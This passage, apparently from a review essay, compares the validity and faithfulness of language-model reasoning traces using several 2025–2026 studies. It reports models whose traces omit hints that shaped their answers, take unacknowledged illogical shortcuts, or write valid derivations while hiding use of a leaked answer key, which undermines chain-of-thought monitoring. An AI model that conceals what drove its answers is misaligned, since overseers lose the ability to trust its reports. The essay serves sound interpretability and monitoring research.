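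The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful reasoning may not matter much to someone checking an argument, because the hint was never one of its premises. Either way, omitting the hint is a serious gap if the goal is to learn what influences the model.

### Steps that look important and steps that matter

A grader reading a trace may assume that the steps that look important are the ones that produced the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested this assumption by measuring each step's effect. They had the model continue 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it, and counted how often it reached its original final answer:

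effect of a step = chance of the original answer after the step − chance before it

This resembles Wang and colleagues' Monte Carlo labels, but Du and colleagues wanted to know what had led to the model's own answer, so they mostly counted that answer, whether or not it was correct.

In one geometry solution, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again, which had no effect on its chance of reaching its final answer. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and that chance rose from about 52% to 94%. Both steps look like routine self-checking, but only the later one led the model to a sign error.

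Steps with a clear effect were rare. In solutions from a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, only about 1.8% of steps changed the chance by more than ten percentage points. The researchers then had language models predict from the text which steps these were. Models with no special training did poorly. Models trained on measured effects did better, but mainly on solutions with wrong answers. Of the 0.5% of steps that the trained models rated most important, 55% to 60% had a clear effect in solutions with wrong answers, compared with 8% to 16% in solutions with right answers. Because the measurements were noisy, even a perfect predictor would have scored only about 60% and 70%, respectively.

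The figure for wrong answers may be higher partly because readers had an easy clue: the step with the largest effect was often the one that stated the answer. The readers in this study were all language models, so people might do better or worse.

A step with little or no measured effect can still be essential to the argument. Suppose a model working out a drug dose calculates 20 × 15 correctly 99 times in 100. Its chance of answering 6 ml is about 99% before it writes "300 mg" and about 100% afterwards, a measured effect of one percentage point. But if someone replaced the 300 with 200, the answer would probably become 4 ml. Corrupting the step tests whether the model uses what it wrote, whereas continuing from before the step only tests whether the model was likely to reach the same answer anyway. Du and colleagues make the same point about logic puzzles that a strong model always solves.

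They also combined their measure with a hint test. Qwen3-1.7B judged 100 real stories in which an online community strongly agreed that the author had behaved badly. The model sided with the author in 37% of the stories without a hint, and in 95% when given a hint that the author wasn't in the wrong. With the hint, the share of traces with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. In many hinted traces, even the steps that mentioned the hint had no clear effect, so a trace can openly acknowledge a hint when none of its steps changed the outcome.

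Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, compare the logic of a trace with the model's behaviour more directly. They first identify the earlier steps that support each step, much as Mukherjee and colleagues did. They then measure how much information the model takes from those steps and how much it takes from the rest of the trace:

unfaithful share = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

D₂ is the total information that the steps in a trace, including the answer, take from their supporting steps. D₁ is the extra information they take from other earlier steps. In the medicine trace, the 4 ml in step 3 should depend on the 200 mg in step 2. If it also depended on the irrelevant statement that the child weighs 20,000 g, that dependence would count towards D₁.

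Liu and colleagues found only a weak or inconsistent relationship between this kind of unfaithfulness and wrong answers, both in mathematics and on questions that combine several facts. Checking answers is therefore a poor way to find unfaithful traces. The measure may also count harmless dependence, such as a step that reuses notation from an earlier one.

### Competing meanings of "faithful"

Papers on reasoning use "faithful" to mean several different things. In evidence checkers such as RAGAS, a response is faithful if the source passages support its claims. This is closer to grounding, and a model could meet this standard without using the passages. These checkers also rarely caught the arguments that failed even though every step had support. FaithSieve's faithfulness score measures whether a Lean translation matches the written step. According to *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*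 (2026), Barez and colleagues count sound procedure as one part of faithfulness, along with causal relevance and completeness, so an invalid trace would be partly unfaithful by definition.

*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also combines validity and faithfulness. Two experts labeled more than 1,000 traces as faithful or unfaithful, using eight signs that a person can find by reading. These include skipped steps, weak or irrelevant justifications, and mostly incoherent reasoning. Skipped steps were the most common sign, at 24%. Many traces with these signs would also fail a test of validity.

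The experts were instructed that a trace with errors can be faithful, and they labelled 189 of the 393 traces with wrong answers as faithful. They labelled 185 of the 790 traces with right answers as unfaithful. But these counts relate faithfulness to the correctness of the answer, not to the validity of the steps.

The experts couldn't observe what had produced the answers. One trace concerns whether "coma" was originally an abbreviation. The model wrote that the word comes from the Greek for "deep sleep" and concluded that it didn't stand for anything. That conclusion is correct and follows well enough from the word's origin, but the experts marked it unfaithful because it overturned the model's earlier reasoning without explanation. Even if they were right about the text, an unexplained reversal wouldn't show that the model had reached its answer in some other way.

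The experts agreed closely (kappa from 0.81 to 0.97), but Shen and colleagues measured this after the experts had discussed their disagreements. The agreement shows that two people can learn to recognise the same signs. Language models reading the traces usually matched the experts' labels better than tests that altered the traces. On logic questions that Llama 3.1 had answered, a language model judging the whole trace scored an F1 of 77.7, while a test that inserted mistakes scored 47.9. But the judge and the experts both relied on the text, so the higher score doesn't make reading the better test of faithfulness.

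An invalid trace does not show what happened inside the model. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on school mathematics problems with traces from unrelated problems. The models never wrote a valid trace, but they correctly answered 82% of problems like those in their training. The paper notes that the models may still have done useful computation internally, and that it did not test whether the traces recorded that computation.

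The two properties overlap in what Arcuschin and colleagues call unfaithful illogical shortcuts, such as the Putnam example. They searched for these in right answers to 215 Putnam problems. A language model identified the steps each argument depended on and answered the researchers' eight yes-or-no questions about them. The researchers then reviewed the flagged cases by hand. A step counted only if it was clearly illogical and the model never acknowledged this in the trace. When the models retried the problems where they had taken shortcuts, 65% of the new solutions contained one, compared with about 19% overall, so the shortcuts weren't random slips.

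If Claude had written "I tried one case and I'm guessing about the rest", the inference would have been just as invalid, but the trace would have described it more faithfully. A grader checking validity should fail both versions, and only someone interested in how the model works has reason to prefer the more faithful one.

### Which property matters

Anyone who wants to know whether a conclusion is true can rely on a valid argument from premises they accept, however it was produced. If a model guesses a theorem and then writes a correct proof, the proof still establishes the theorem, even though the model didn't use it to arrive at the guess. Once the steps have passed a reliable check, testing whether they are faithful adds nothing for this purpose.

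This defence is strongest for proofs. When steps only make a conclusion reasonable, evidence that the trace leaves out can overturn it. Suppose a model recommends sending a patient home because the prompt mentions that the ward is short of beds. Its trace cites a normal blood test and a good night's sleep, but not the fever that began that morning. The cited facts may support each step well, and a physician would need the full chart to find the omission. A grader who knew that the bed shortage had led to the recommendation would have a good reason to look for missing evidence.

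Readers also need a chain of thought to be faithful if they want to use it to predict the model's other answers. Anyone who read Gemini's argument about the two hemispheres would expect it to answer yes when the question was reversed. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for such inconsistencies in 4,834 pairs of opposite questions. The share of pairs that met their criteria ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini. These are old models, and most of their answers were consistent. But a validity grader who saw only one trace from each pair could not identify the inconsistent pairs.

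Monitoring a model for misconduct also depends on faithfulness, because a model that finds a leaked answer key can write a valid derivation of the answer without mentioning the key. In Young's study, Claude judged that about 22% of the traces that followed a hint about the automatic grader didn't acknowledge relying on the hint. Rewarding valid steps wouldn't necessarily help, because a PRM that sees only the text gives a step the same score whether or not the model used it.

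Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that traces are more useful for discounting answers than for certifying them. This is right if certifying an answer means confirming how the model reached it. A visible flaw is a reason for doubt whatever caused it, but even when a trace has no visible flaws, something it doesn't mention may have influenced the answer. The conclusion is too pessimistic for proofs, because a valid written proof establishes the result however the model found it.

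Nwadike and colleagues argue that validity bears most directly on claims about a model's reasoning ability. A faithful trace, which records exactly what the model relied on, could still show only that it reasoned badly. They think researchers should measure and improve faithfulness, but that traces can be useful evidence without being perfectly faithful. They recommend checking validity mechanically where possible, and consider grading against written criteria weaker evidence.

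A valid chain of thought is persuasive evidence that a model can construct valid arguments, but less persuasive evidence that it can find answers for itself. A model that has seen the answer may be able to justify it without being able to discover it, much as a student can work backwards from the solutions at the end of a textbook. Testing models on new problems, with no hints or leaked answers, makes this less likely and doesn't require access to the model's internal activity.

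### When only a summary is available

For some commercial models, developers release only a summary of the trace, as *MoReBench* found with GPT-5, so a validity grade applies to the summary. Summarizing can remove a false start, supply a missing link or omit a step that the argument needs. A valid summary can therefore describe an invalid trace, and a gap in the summary may not exist in the trace.

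Tests of faithfulness are limited even more when outside researchers have only a summary of the trace. If the summary doesn't mention a hint, they can't tell whether the trace did. They also can't insert a mistake into a trace they don't have, and editing the summary wouldn't help because the model didn't use it to produce its answer.

Young's comparison of full traces with final answers suggests how much a shorter text can leave out. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Summaries of traces may preserve more, because final answers are not written as summaries and short ones have little room for explanation. Checking this requires comparing the summaries with the full traces, which usually requires the developer's cooperation.

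Outside researchers can still run tests that need only the answers, such as checking whether a hint changes a model's choice or whether the model answers no to two opposite questions. These tests can reveal an influence, but not whether the model acknowledged it in the full trace.
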